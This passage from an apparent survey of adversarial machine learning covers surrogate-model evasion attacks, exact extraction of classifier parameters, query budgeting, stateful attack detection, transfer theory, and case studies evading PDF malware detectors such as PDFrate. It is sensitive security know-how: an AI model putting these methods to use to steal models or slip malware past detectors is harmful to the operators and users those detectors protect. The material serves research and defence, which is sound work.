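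| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

Papernot and colleagues later found in Amazon's documentation that its service used logistic regression, but they never learned what Google used. Amazon's use of logistic regression helps explain why the simpler surrogate did so well with 800 queries.

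These tests showed that an attacker could succeed without knowing the algorithm or the parameters, and with only a few hundred queries. The rates do not measure how often an outsider would succeed against any hosted model. The attackers had chosen the task and the training data themselves, and their starting digits for Amazon and Google came from the same collection as the target's. Any of nine wrong labels counted as success, and a change of 0.3 per pixel is large. Both services also mislabelled about 8% of the unaltered digits.

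Surrogates trained on queries also bypassed some defences. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on attack samples with pixel changes of 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. The direct attack succeeded on 10.12% of samples and the surrogate attack on 38.54%, the sign of gradient masking described earlier. When they trained the defence with changes of 0.3, the success rates were 0.91% and 1.31% respectively.

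### From approximate to exact copies

A learned surrogate approximates the target, but for some models an attacker can calculate the target's parameters instead. The simplest case is a linear classifier with continuous features that returns only labels. Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper includes such a method as well as the spam attack described earlier.

The linear classifier from the earlier example, g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6, gives the malicious sample (2, 1) a score of 4. The label changes if the attacker lowers x₁ alone by 4/3 or x₂ alone by 1. The weights are inversely proportional to these distances, so their ratio is 3 to 4, and either crossing point then fixes the constant term. By repeatedly halving an interval, he can locate each crossing point to within about a millionth of the starting range in 20 queries. He never learns the overall scale of the weights, but multiplying the weights and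 the constant term by the same positive number changes no label.

Extraction is much easier when the target returns scores. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, credit Florian Tramèr and colleagues with the exact extraction of linear models in 2016. A logistic regression returns a probability p, and its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the linear score. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the n unknown weights and the constant, so n + 1 suitable queries determine them all. In the example, the log-odds at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are −6, −3 and −2, so the weights are 3 and 4. A spam filter with 20,000 words would take 20,001 queries. Tramèr and colleagues also recovered decision trees by working out each query's path through the tree.

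Neural networks are harder to recover because their scores are not linear. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, w·x + b). Along a straight line through the input space, the raw output of such a network consists of straight segments, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker measures how the slope changes at a kink in each input direction and so recovers the weights of the neuron that switches there, up to a common factor. If the network has one hidden layer, he can then find the output layer by solving linear equations.

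*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* describes the first practical version of this attack, which requires raw outputs with 64-bit precision. For deeper networks, the attacker recovers the first layer, treats its outputs as the inputs of the next, and repeats this layer by layer. Small errors in one layer grow in the following ones, which is one reason extending the method took years.

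Two papers from September 2026 relax the requirements in different ways. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do not assume that the attacker knows the number or size of the hidden layers. Their attacker guesses the size of a layer, starts the extraction and looks for patterns that show whether the guess was right. If he assumes too many neurons, for example, the weights recovered for the next layer end in a row of zeros. The method found the right architecture for every network they tested, although in three runs they supplied the correct signs of the weights.

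Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extract trained networks from labels alone. Their attacker cannot see the kinks in the output where a neuron switches on or off, but the boundary between two labels also bends at these switches. Earlier label-only methods either took exponential time or had not been completed on a trained deep network without access to its internals. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active.

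| Target | What it returns | What the attacker must know | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, continuous features | Labels | Features | About 20 per feature |
| Logistic regression, n features | Probabilities | Features | n + 1 |
| Network with one hidden layer, 12,500 to 100,000 parameters | Raw outputs | Type of network | 150,000 to 1.2 million |
| Small networks with two or three hidden layers | Raw outputs | Type of network, but not its depth or width | 280,000 to 14 million |
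| Networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Labels | Full architecture | 5 billion to 106 billion |

The smallest network in the last row has only about 13,500 parameters. At a thousand queries per second, copying it would take two months, and copying one with six hidden layers would take more than three years. The attacker must also be able to submit any list of numbers as input, which rules out many systems that accept only real files or emails. Ito and colleagues report at least 98.4% agreement between the copies and the targets, but they measured it on random noise rather than on the digits and clothing that the networks had learned to recognise.

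No method can copy every network with few queries. The 2019 study proves that some very small networks respond only on a tiny part of the input space, so an attacker may have to search the whole space to find it. If each feature takes 256 values, copying a network with one layer of 12 neurons can require on the order of 256⁴ queries, or about 4 billion, even when the network returns raw outputs.

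### When a copy gives perfect knowledge

An attacker does not need the target's exact parameters to evade it as effectively as with perfect knowledge. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving all those out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so an attacker could not distinguish the two versions with any number of queries. The attacker needs only a copy that ranks the samples in the feasible set in the same order as the target. The same sample then has the lowest score on both, and the attacker reaches the worst case that the perfect-knowledge test measures.

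Agreement on labels alone is slightly weaker. If the surrogate and the target give every feasible sample the same label, any sample that evades one evades the other. But the attacker may not find the sample that evades the target by the largest margin, and could fail if the designer later tightens the threshold.

Small errors in the copy may not matter. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* describes a version of the attack that used further training to repair some of the errors. It copied networks with up to 400,000 parameters. The largest copy agreed with its target on 99.31% of test images, and all the attack samples made on the copies fooled the targets. Learned surrogates seldom come close to these results.

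A designer whose small model returns precise scores should therefore assume that attackers can obtain perfect knowledge of it. Returning only labels, or adding noise to the scores, defeated the 2019 extraction method. Ito and colleagues have since shown that extraction is possible even when the scores are hidden, but the attack that used the fewest queries still needed about 35,000 times as many as the 2019 attack on a shallower network of similar size.

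### Dividing a limited number of queries

An attacker uses queries both to train the surrogate and to submit finished attack samples to the target, and each query may cost money or attract attention. Suppose he has 1,000 queries. If he spends 200 on training and 40% of his attack samples then succeed, he gets 320 past the target. Spending 400 on training might raise the success rate to 55% and the total to 330. Spending 600 might raise the rate to 60%, but the total would fall to 240. He does not know these rates in advance, so he cannot work out the best time to stop training.

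*AMEBA* (Cazzaro, 2021) chooses before each query whether to train the surrogate or attack the target. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose success rates are unknown. It makes each choice by Thompson sampling, a standard method that keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range and takes the option with the higher draw. An option that keeps succeeding gets chosen more often, but the method still tries the other occasionally.

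Cazzaro compared AMEBA with an attacker who trains first, attacks afterwards, and knows the best moment to switch. AMEBA found nearly as many successful samples as this attacker in the worst case and many more in the best case. An evaluator who fixes the number of training queries in advance may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with the same total number of queries. The number of successful samples for a given number of queries is a better measure to report than the transfer rate, because achieving a high transfer rate may take most of the queries.

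### A guarantee of success, and its conditions

Surrogate attacks normally come with no guarantee that they will work on a particular sample. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove that, under certain assumptions, their attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. It trains a surrogate for one sample x at a time:

1. Query the target for the labels of about 300 samples, chosen for their closeness to x.
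2. Train a surrogate that gives all of them the target's labels by a clear margin.
3. Search within a distance δ of x for a sample z that fools the surrogate.
4. Submit z to the target. If the target is fooled too, stop.
5. Otherwise, add z to the training set with the label that the target gave it. Restrict the search to a smaller region around z and return to step 2.

Distance here means the largest change to any pixel. The radius of the new region is t times the distance between the last two attack samples, where t is slightly less than 1, so after j failed rounds the radius is at most t^j·δ.

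The proof relies on the region becoming so small that the attack cannot fail. After a failed attempt, the next surrogate must give z the target's label, and the score for that label must exceed every other score by more than 2ε. If no score can change by more than γ per unit of distance, the surrogate's label cannot change within ε/γ of z. But Chistyakova and Pautov assume that the search in step 3 always fools the surrogate. These two claims contradict each other once t^j·δ is no larger than ε/γ, so the attack must have succeeded on the target by then. With t = 0.99, δ = 0.125, ε = 0.1 and γ = 10, that happens after at most 252 rounds.

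The theorem depends mostly on the assumption about step 3, that the search fools the surrogate in every round. If a target gives every sample within δ of x the same correct label, no attack on it can succeed, so either the search must fail at some point or another assumption must be false. An evaluator therefore can't use the theorem to show in advance that a target is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov consider the assumptions verifiable in practice, but an evaluator can verify the assumption about step 3 only by running the attack and checking whether the search succeeds in each round.

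In the experiments, the attack succeeded on all 100 test images in every setting. Several older attacks that have no guarantee did too, though usually with larger changes. For a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack used about 490 queries per image, and its largest pixel change averaged 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the next best method. The 0.153 average exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125, possibly because the experiments add a random offset to the starting image. The theorem as stated does not cover samples outside that radius.

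### Detecting the queries

A defender who sees all the queries can look for signs of an attack in the sequence. This is called stateful detection because the detector remembers earlier queries. Most such detectors look for similar queries, because an attacker searching for the boundary near one image may send thousands of slightly different versions of it, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight, for instance, computes short fingerprints from parts of each image and raises an alarm when too many match those of an earlier query.

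Similar queries can also be innocent, since a surveillance camera sends almost identical frames all day, so Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second test based on how the target's scores change over time. An attacker uses earlier answers to choose each query, so the scores follow a pattern that Lee and colleagues do not expect from the camera's frames. Their detector found up to 100% of attack sequences and raised false alarms on at most 6% of innocent ones, compared with 97% and 42% for other recent detectors.

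A false positive rate of 6% can still be too high when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,010 query sequences are attacks, a detector with these rates finds all 10 but also flags 600 innocent sequences, so fewer than 2% of the sequences it flags are attacks. Blocking every flagged account would then harm customers more than attackers.

These detectors are designed for attacks that search near one sample, and Lee and colleagues do not aim theirs at surrogate training. An attacker who uses the target to label a varied collection of his own emails sends queries much like anyone else's. Similarity detectors should be more likely to catch the method of Papernot and colleagues, whose made-up samples each lie close to an earlier query, and "Contract and Conquer", which sends attempts from a shrinking region. But an attacker can spread his queries over several accounts, which defeats any detector that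 examines each account separately. Training a surrogate on true labels requires no queries to the target, so a detector cannot catch it at that stage.

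## Why an attack on the surrogate works on the target

An attack can succeed even when the surrogate is a poor copy of the target, as in Papernot and colleagues' tests on MetaMind's classifier. To alter a particular sample, the attacker mainly needs to know which direction of change lowers the target's score. A surrogate that mislabels many samples can still approximate that direction.

Demontis and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested it on images of digits and on Android malware.

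### The loss increase

Let x⁰ be a malicious sample and δ̂ the change that the attacker works out on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues define the transfer of the attack as the target's loss on the altered sample:

T = ℓ(x⁰ + δ̂).

For a malicious sample, their loss is simply ℓ(x) = −g(x). The sample therefore evades the target when T is above 0, and a larger T means that it does so by a wider margin. For small changes the loss is nearly linear, so

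T ≈ ℓ(x⁰) + δ̂ · ∇ℓ(x⁰).

With a Euclidean budget ε, the attacker moves the full distance ε along the surrogate's loss gradient ∇ℓ̂:

δ̂ = ε ∇ℓ̂(x⁰) / ‖∇ℓ̂(x⁰)‖.

Substituting this into the approximation gives the increase in the target's loss,

Δℓ ≈ ε ‖∇ℓ(x⁰)‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with perfect knowledge follows the target's own gradient, so θ is 0 and the increase is ε‖∇ℓ(x⁰)‖. A surrogate attack matches this value only if the two gradients point the same way. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the surrogate's scores are on the same scale as the target's.

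In the earlier linear example, with target weights (3, 4) and a starting score of 4, the white-box attack lowers the score by 5 per unit of distance and evades after 0.8 units. A surrogate with weights (4, 3) has a cosine of (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96 with the target. The score therefore falls by 5 × 0.96 = 4.8 per unit, as found earlier, and the attack evades after about 0.83 units. A surrogate with weights (4, −3) has a cosine of 0. An attack on it moves the sample parallel to the target's boundary, so the target's score stays at 4 however large the budget is.

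For a linear target, a surrogate attack needs 1/cos θ times the white-box budget, where θ is the angle between the surrogate's and the target's weight vectors. An angle of 16 degrees, as with the weights (4, 3), adds about 4% to the budget, and a cosine of 0.5 doubles it.

An attacker who stops at the surrogate's boundary leaves no margin for differences between the surrogate and the target. If the surrogate with weights (4, 3) also gives x⁰ a score of 4, the attacker stops after 0.8 units, where the target's score is still 0.16.

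### The same surrogates under other budgets

The cosine is exact only for Euclidean budgets. Under a Manhattan budget, the attacker uses only the surrogate's largest weight, and with a limit on each feature, only the signs of its weights. The table shows how far the target's score falls per unit of budget.

| Budget | White-box attack | Surrogate (4, 3) | Surrogate (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | 4.8 | 0 |
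| Manhattan | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Limit on each feature | 7 | 7 | −1 (the score rises) |

Under a Manhattan budget, the surrogate that was useless under a Euclidean budget works as well as the other one, because both lead the attacker to lower x₁. With a limit on each feature, attacking one surrogate works as well as the white-box attack, while attacking the other makes the sample look more malicious to the target. For these budgets, a reported cosine is only a rough guide to how well an attack transfers.

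### Three measures

Demontis and colleagues derive three measures from this analysis and average each over many starting samples:

- **Gradient size,** S = ‖∇ℓ(x⁰)‖, computed on the target. A larger S means that the same change can raise the loss further.
- **Gradient alignment,** R = cos θ, computed on both models.
- **Variability of the loss,** V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])², computed on the surrogate. E is the average over surrogates trained on different samples from the same distribution.

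Regularisation usually makes S smaller, because it penalises functions that change steeply. But S can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm. Doubling a classifier's weights and constant term doubles S without changing any label it assigns, so a large S may reflect only the scale of the scores.

To illustrate V, suppose an attacker trains three surrogates on different data and computes their losses at one attack sample. Losses of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 have a variance of about 0.03, while losses of −1, 1 and 3 have the same mean but a variance of about 2.7. In the second case, an attack on any one surrogate may exploit a quirk of that surrogate's training data that the target does not share. The attacker can estimate V by retraining on parts of his own data, but he needs the target to compute S or R.

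### Handwritten digits

The digit experiment used the ten random splits described earlier, with 784 pixels per image. For each algorithm, Demontis and colleagues trained a weakly regularised, high-complexity model and a strongly regularised, low-complexity one:

| Algorithm | High complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100 | C = 0.01 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | C = 100 | C = 1 |
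| Logistic regression | C = 10 | C = 1 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1 | α = 10 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 |
| Random forest, 30 trees | Unlimited depth | Depth up to 8 |

A smaller C or a larger α means stronger regularisation. The attacker altered both 8s and 9s, with Euclidean budgets up to 5.

The white-box tests left out the random forests, which have no usable gradient. In each remaining pair, the low-complexity model had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. Logistic regression with C = 10 had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable classifier, so S cannot reliably compare the vulnerability of different algorithms.

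In the transfer tests, attacks built on low-complexity surrogates worked better on average, most clearly at a budget of 2. The reported p-values imply that, for every algorithm with a usable gradient, attacks built on the low-complexity surrogate worked better in all ten splits. This advantage remained when the surrogates had only 20% of the data. Attacks built on surrogates with a higher V transferred less well.

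Demontis and colleagues checked alignment in two ways. Pairs of models with a higher cosine produced more similar changes to the image, but this is close to what the cosine measures. In the better test, they compared the cosine with the ratio of the target's error under surrogate attack to its error under white-box attack. The cosine and this ratio were significantly correlated at a budget of 1, as the formula predicts.

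Random forests were easy to fool with samples made on most other models, although the formula does not apply to them. In one tree, a node labelled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the label. Training bases thresholds on values that occur in the data, so the threshold for a pixel that is nearly always black in one class can be very close to 0. A Euclidean attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree.

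### Android malware

The second experiment used the Drebin collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. An app counted as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. Demontis and colleagues used 30,000 apps for training, apparently for each of the two classifiers, and 66,944 for testing. From about a million yes-or-no features, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses, they kept the 5,000 that best separated the classes. Dropping the other features lowered detection by about 2% on average.

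The attacker started from 1,000 malicious apps and could add up to 30 features to each but not remove any. Demontis and colleagues set each target's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and measured the share of malicious apps that the target labelled legitimate.

The main results were the same. Strongly regularised targets resisted white-box attacks better, and strongly regularised surrogates produced attacks that transferred better. At a budget of 30 features, the p-values imply that attacks from the low-complexity surrogate transferred better in at least nine of the ten repetitions for every algorithm tested.

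Random forests, however, were much harder to evade than in the digit experiment. Changing 30 of 5,000 features leaves many trees unaffected, whereas the digit attack could alter nearly every pixel. The same kind of classifier can therefore be easy or hard to evade, depending on what the attacker is allowed to change.

### Why the gradients align at all

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. For images of 784 pixels, the cosine of the angle between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.036, and the chance that it falls outside the range −0.2 to 0.2 is less than one in a million. If separately trained classifiers had unrelated gradients, surrogate attacks with a Euclidean budget would hardly ever work.

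Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute transfer to the similar functions that models learn from similar data and objectives. They consider two networks that compute the same function, but one's internal representation is a random rotation of the other's. A change to the input has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker computes the best change to one network's internal representation and applies it to the other's, the ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is the cosine of a random angle, with mean 0 and variance 1/H for H internal dimensions.

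One experiment used ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Attacks on the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks the attacker had not used. Attacks on hidden layers lost most of their success on those networks.

This favours an evasion attacker, who can normally change only the input, provided that his surrogate uses the same input features as the target. If he guesses the features wrongly, he computes a gradient for quantities that the target may ignore. This fits the results of Suciu and colleagues, whose attackers rarely succeeded when they lacked many of the target's features.

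### Why simpler surrogates transferred better

Part of a surrogate's gradient reflects the task, and part reflects chance features of its training data. Suppose, as a simplification, that the surrogate's and target's gradients share a component of length 1, and that each also has its own component, orthogonal to the shared one and to the other's. If the two separate components also have length 1, the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.5. If regularisation halves the surrogate's own component and leaves the shared one intact, the cosine rises to about 0.63. This improvement comes from changing only the surrogate, which is why a simple surrogate can work well even against a complex target.

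Averaging the gradients of four complex surrogates would have the same effect in this example if the components specific to each gradient were independent. Demontis and colleagues note that one strongly regularised surrogate gives a similar benefit with less computation.

A complex surrogate also has a more irregular loss, so an attacker maximizing it may stop at a local peak close to x⁰ that the target doesn't have. On a smoother surrogate he usually has to change the sample more, but the result depends less on details specific to the surrogate. The advice to use a smoother surrogate applies to evasion. In the poisoning experiments from the same study, the best surrogates generally had about the same complexity as the target.

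More recent work mostly supports choosing smooth surrogates. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) describes a method that smooths the surrogate's loss in about ten steps. Smoothing helped especially when the surrogate and target had different architectures. Optimising harder against the surrogate was not enough by itself. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the surrogates most biased towards simple patterns gave the most effective attacks, although one intermediate setting did not fit the trend.

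Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, study attacks on several surrogates at once and bound how far the sample found falls short of the most transferable one possible. The bound shrinks as the surrogates become more numerous, more independent and simpler, but they recommend reducing complexity only when the surrogates overfit. Making every surrogate simple can also make them alike, which loses some of the benefit of using several.

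Adversarial training usually smooths a network too, but the evidence on whether it makes a better surrogate is mixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that samples made on adversarially trained surrogates fooled a wider range of targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared defended models with one another and found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its samples transferred. The correlation coefficients ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, but with only about ten models, a coefficient has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

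### When a less smooth target is harder to hit

Demontis and colleagues advise designers to prefer simple, strongly regularised targets because their gradients are smaller. But the loss increase from a surrogate attack depends on the size of the target's gradient, S, multiplied by its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, R, and a change in training can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose one target has a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.9 with the surrogate's gradient, and another has a gradient of length 8 and a cosine of 0.4. Per unit of perturbation, the white-box attack raises the loss by 5 on the first target and 8 on the second, while the surrogate attack raises it by 4.5 and 3.2. If both targets start with the same score, the second is more vulnerable to the white-box attack but less vulnerable to the surrogate attack.

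In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) observed a conflict of this kind between transfer attacks and query attacks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, which set the size of training steps. Lower rates tend to produce less smooth models. The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings, and the query attack used up to 500 queries to the target to search for a successful sample. Both could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

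| Learning rate | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Demontis and colleagues associated weaker weight decay with more vulnerable neural networks, but it also improved resistance to transferred samples. A designer who tested only with surrogates might therefore choose the settings that make the classifier easiest to attack by queries.

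Zimmer and Karame's theoretical explanation is less convincing than their measurements. They derive an upper bound on the probability of transfer and argue that it falls as the target becomes less smooth. But in the printed formula, more curvature in the target raises the bound if everything else stays the same. The argument works only if gradient alignment falls enough to compensate, and they rely on earlier work and their own measurements to show that it does. Part of the improvement may also come from training the target differently from the surrogates, which all used default settings. An attacker who knew about the target's lower learning rate could try it on the surrogates too.

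### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula gives a linear estimate because it uses only the gradients at x⁰. If the target's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the true loss increase can differ from this estimate by up to βε²/2. For example, suppose a nonlinear target has the same values at x⁰ as before, with a score of 4, a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.96. With β = 2 and a budget of 0.9, the estimated fall in score is 4.32, but the true fall could be between 3.51 and 5.13. The attack might fail, because it needs a fall of at least 4, and success is guaranteed only from a budget of about 1.07.

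*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a similar limit on curvature to prove that one way of matching image regions on a surrogate has more effect on the target than a simpler way. The proof covers a single gradient step, with both methods starting from the same point, while real attacks usually take many steps. It also relies on assumptions about the target's gradient that an outsider can't check.

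The derivation also ignores limits on how the attacker can change individual features. In the Drebin experiment, the attacker could only add features, so agreement between the two models about features already present did not help him. A cosine computed over all features can therefore be high even if the models disagree about the ones he can change.

Alignment alone also cannot explain why transfer often works better in one direction than in the other, because the cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever one serves as the surrogate. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks made on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, succeeded much less often against the transformer ViT-B/16 than attacks made on ViT-B/16 did against Inception-v3, whatever the attack method. The difference could come from the targets' gradient sizes, the distance from each sample to the boundary,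 or how stable each model is as a surrogate.

### Judging alignment without the target

An outsider cannot compute R because it requires the target's gradient. If the target returns precise scores, he can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes 785 queries for a digit with 784 pixels. But he could then attack that sample by following the estimated gradient, without needing a surrogate.

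The same obstacle appears in Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. Leaving out some correction terms, their bound is

failure on the target ≤ failure on the surrogates + sharpness + discrepancy.

Failure is the attacker's expected loss, which is low when the attack works. Sharpness is how much worse the attack can do on the surrogates if the sample moves slightly, so it is high for a sample that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary. The attacker can estimate and reduce both. Discrepancy is how differently surrogates and targets respond to samples that fool the surrogates. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute it without the target. They try to reduce it by choosing varied surrogates, but if it is large, low failure and sharpness don't guarantee that the attack will work on the target.

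A designer has the target and can compute R for many candidate surrogates without running any attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports such measurements for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even across different architectures and sizes. Including a defended surrogate also made attacks less effective against ordinary targets, so an attacker who does not know whether the target has a defence cannot just pick the most robust surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) proposes choosing a surrogate by comparing maps of each system's sensitivity to its inputs, computed on 100 correctly classified samples. But if the designer uses the target's gradient to select the surrogate, the simulated attacker has more information than an outsider would.

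*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares the computing resources of attackers and defenders without using gradients. It proves that for every classification task that is easy enough to learn, at least one of two things exists: an attacker with resources of order S who can fool every defender with resources much smaller than √S, or a defender with resources of order S who can resist or detect every equally limited attacker. Because the attacker may choose any inputs that defenders can't tell from natural ones, the theorem does not show whether someone can disguise a particular piece of malware within a given budget, or which surrogate he should use.

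### One particular wrong label

With more than two classes, transfer is harder if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. That class must outscore every other class on the target, whereas an attacker who will accept any wrong label needs only one wrong class to outscore the true class.

Suppose the target classifier scores a picture of a cat as 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". An attacker uses a surrogate to alter the picture, aiming for "truck", and the target's scores change to 2.5, 3.5 and 3. The target now classifies the picture as "dog", so the attack succeeds if the attacker wanted any error, but fails if the attacker needed "truck".

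Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, tested a surrogate attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used Papernot and colleagues' query method to train an 8-layer surrogate for a 16-layer target. The target assigned attack samples the attacker's chosen wrong label 56% of the time, and some wrong label more than 80% of the time.

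These figures come from one attack on one pair of models in 2019, so they do not show how much worse targeted attacks transfer in general. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the image attacks also aimed at a chosen label and were almost as effective on another network. However, those networks shared an architecture and training data, and the attack could change the images much more than is usual.

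## Tests on malware detectors, in the laboratory and in use

Much of the evidence so far comes from images, where an attacker can change any pixel. An attacker has less freedom with malware, because the modified file must still do its damage. An outsider also rarely knows exactly which features a detector uses. Researchers have nevertheless tried surrogate attacks on detectors they trained themselves, on a public scanning service, and on commercial antivirus products.

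### The PDF experiment of 2013

PDF files are a popular way to spread malware because they can contain scripts, Flash content and whole programs. A PDF consists of linked objects, and keywords in the file give the type of each object. Biggio and colleagues described a file by how often each keyword occurs in it. It is difficult to remove an object without corrupting the file, but the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. The simulated attacker could therefore only increase the keyword counts. The limit on the number of added keywords ranged from 0 to 50.

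Biggio and colleagues randomly split their 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files into training and test sets of equal size, and did this five times. Each training set yielded about 100 keywords. They capped every keyword's count at 100 to limit the influence of a few extreme files. The targets were linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, and neural networks with one hidden layer.

They measured the share of malicious files that went undetected at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A test set held only about 250 legitimate files, so this rate means roughly one false alarm, and a larger collection might have given a noticeably different threshold.

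The attacker with limited knowledge knew the keywords and the type of classifier. This attacker trained a surrogate on 100 files labeled by the target, which had itself been trained on 500. Biggio and colleagues trained five such surrogates for each split and averaged the results.

With perfect knowledge, the attacker got almost every malicious file past the linear SVMs by adding 5 to 10 keywords, however strongly the designer had regularised them. The attack kept adding the keyword whose weight most helped evasion until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. Evading the RBF SVMs took somewhat more keywords. An attacker with a surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than one with perfect knowledge.

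Surrogates trained on the true labels of the surrogate files worked about as well as those trained on the targets' answers, because the targets classified almost all of these files correctly.

### Why the neural networks looked secure

The neural networks seemed much more secure than the SVMs against plain gradient descent. The networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps for many malicious files.

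Adding the mimicry term restarted the stalled search, and evasion rates rose clearly for both the attacker with perfect knowledge and the one with a surrogate. Biggio and colleagues set the term's weight λ to 500, with a bandwidth h of 10 and at most n = 50 nearby legitimate files. This made the factor λ/(nh) about 1, which matches the range of the network's output, from 0 to 1.

The same term made the attack on the linear SVMs less effective, because the detour towards legitimate files used up part of the budget. The attacker also couldn't imitate a legitimate file that contained some keyword fewer times than his own file did. A designer would therefore have needed to run the attack both with and without the term to compare the classifiers fairly.

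Biggio and colleagues suggested building classifiers that enclose the legitimate samples more tightly, so that an attacker has to imitate those samples closely, which may be impossible when the file must contain a working exploit. They expected the more secure classifiers to raise more false alarms.

### PDFrate, a detector in use

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov, two members of the 2013 team, attacked PDFrate, a public website that other people had built to score uploaded PDF files. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious. The trees used 202 features, such as file size, page count and the length of the author's name.

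Much of what an attacker needed was public:

- **Features.** PDFrate's designers had described 135 of the 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to extract these, and refined it by comparing its output with the information that PDFrate displayed about test files. They could change 68 features, 33 of them only upwards.
- **Training data.** PDFrate had learned from 10,000 files in the Contagio collection, and its designers had published a list identifying them. Šrndić and Laskov found all but one.
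- **Classifier.** The type of classifier and its settings were known.

To simulate attackers who knew less, they replaced some of these parts. The substitute data were about 10,000 other files. The malicious ones came from VirusTotal, an online service that checks files with many virus scanners, and the legitimate ones came from web searches. The substitute classifier was an SVM with an RBF kernel. They named each scenario after what the attacker knew: F for features, T for training data and C for the classifier.

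They used two attacks. In the simpler one, called mimicry, the attacker copies the changeable features of a legitimate file into his malicious file. He tries this with 30 legitimate files and submits the version that his own classifier scores lowest. The other was the 2013 gradient descent attack with its mimicry term. A random forest has no usable gradient, so they could run this attack only on the SVMs.

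Šrndić and Laskov started from 100 malicious files in PDFrate's training data, 97 of which PDFrate scored at 100%. They prepared every attack offline and uploaded only the finished files. The table gives the median scores PDFrate returned for them.

| Scenario | Attacker's data | Attacker's classifier | Mimicry | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | His own | SVM | 42% | About 33% |
| FC | His own | Random forest | 37% | Not possible |
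| FT | PDFrate's | SVM | Between 29% and 42% | 29% |
| FTC | PDFrate's | Random forest | 28% | Not possible |

PDFrate's designers had not specified a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed in every test except mimicry in scenario F.

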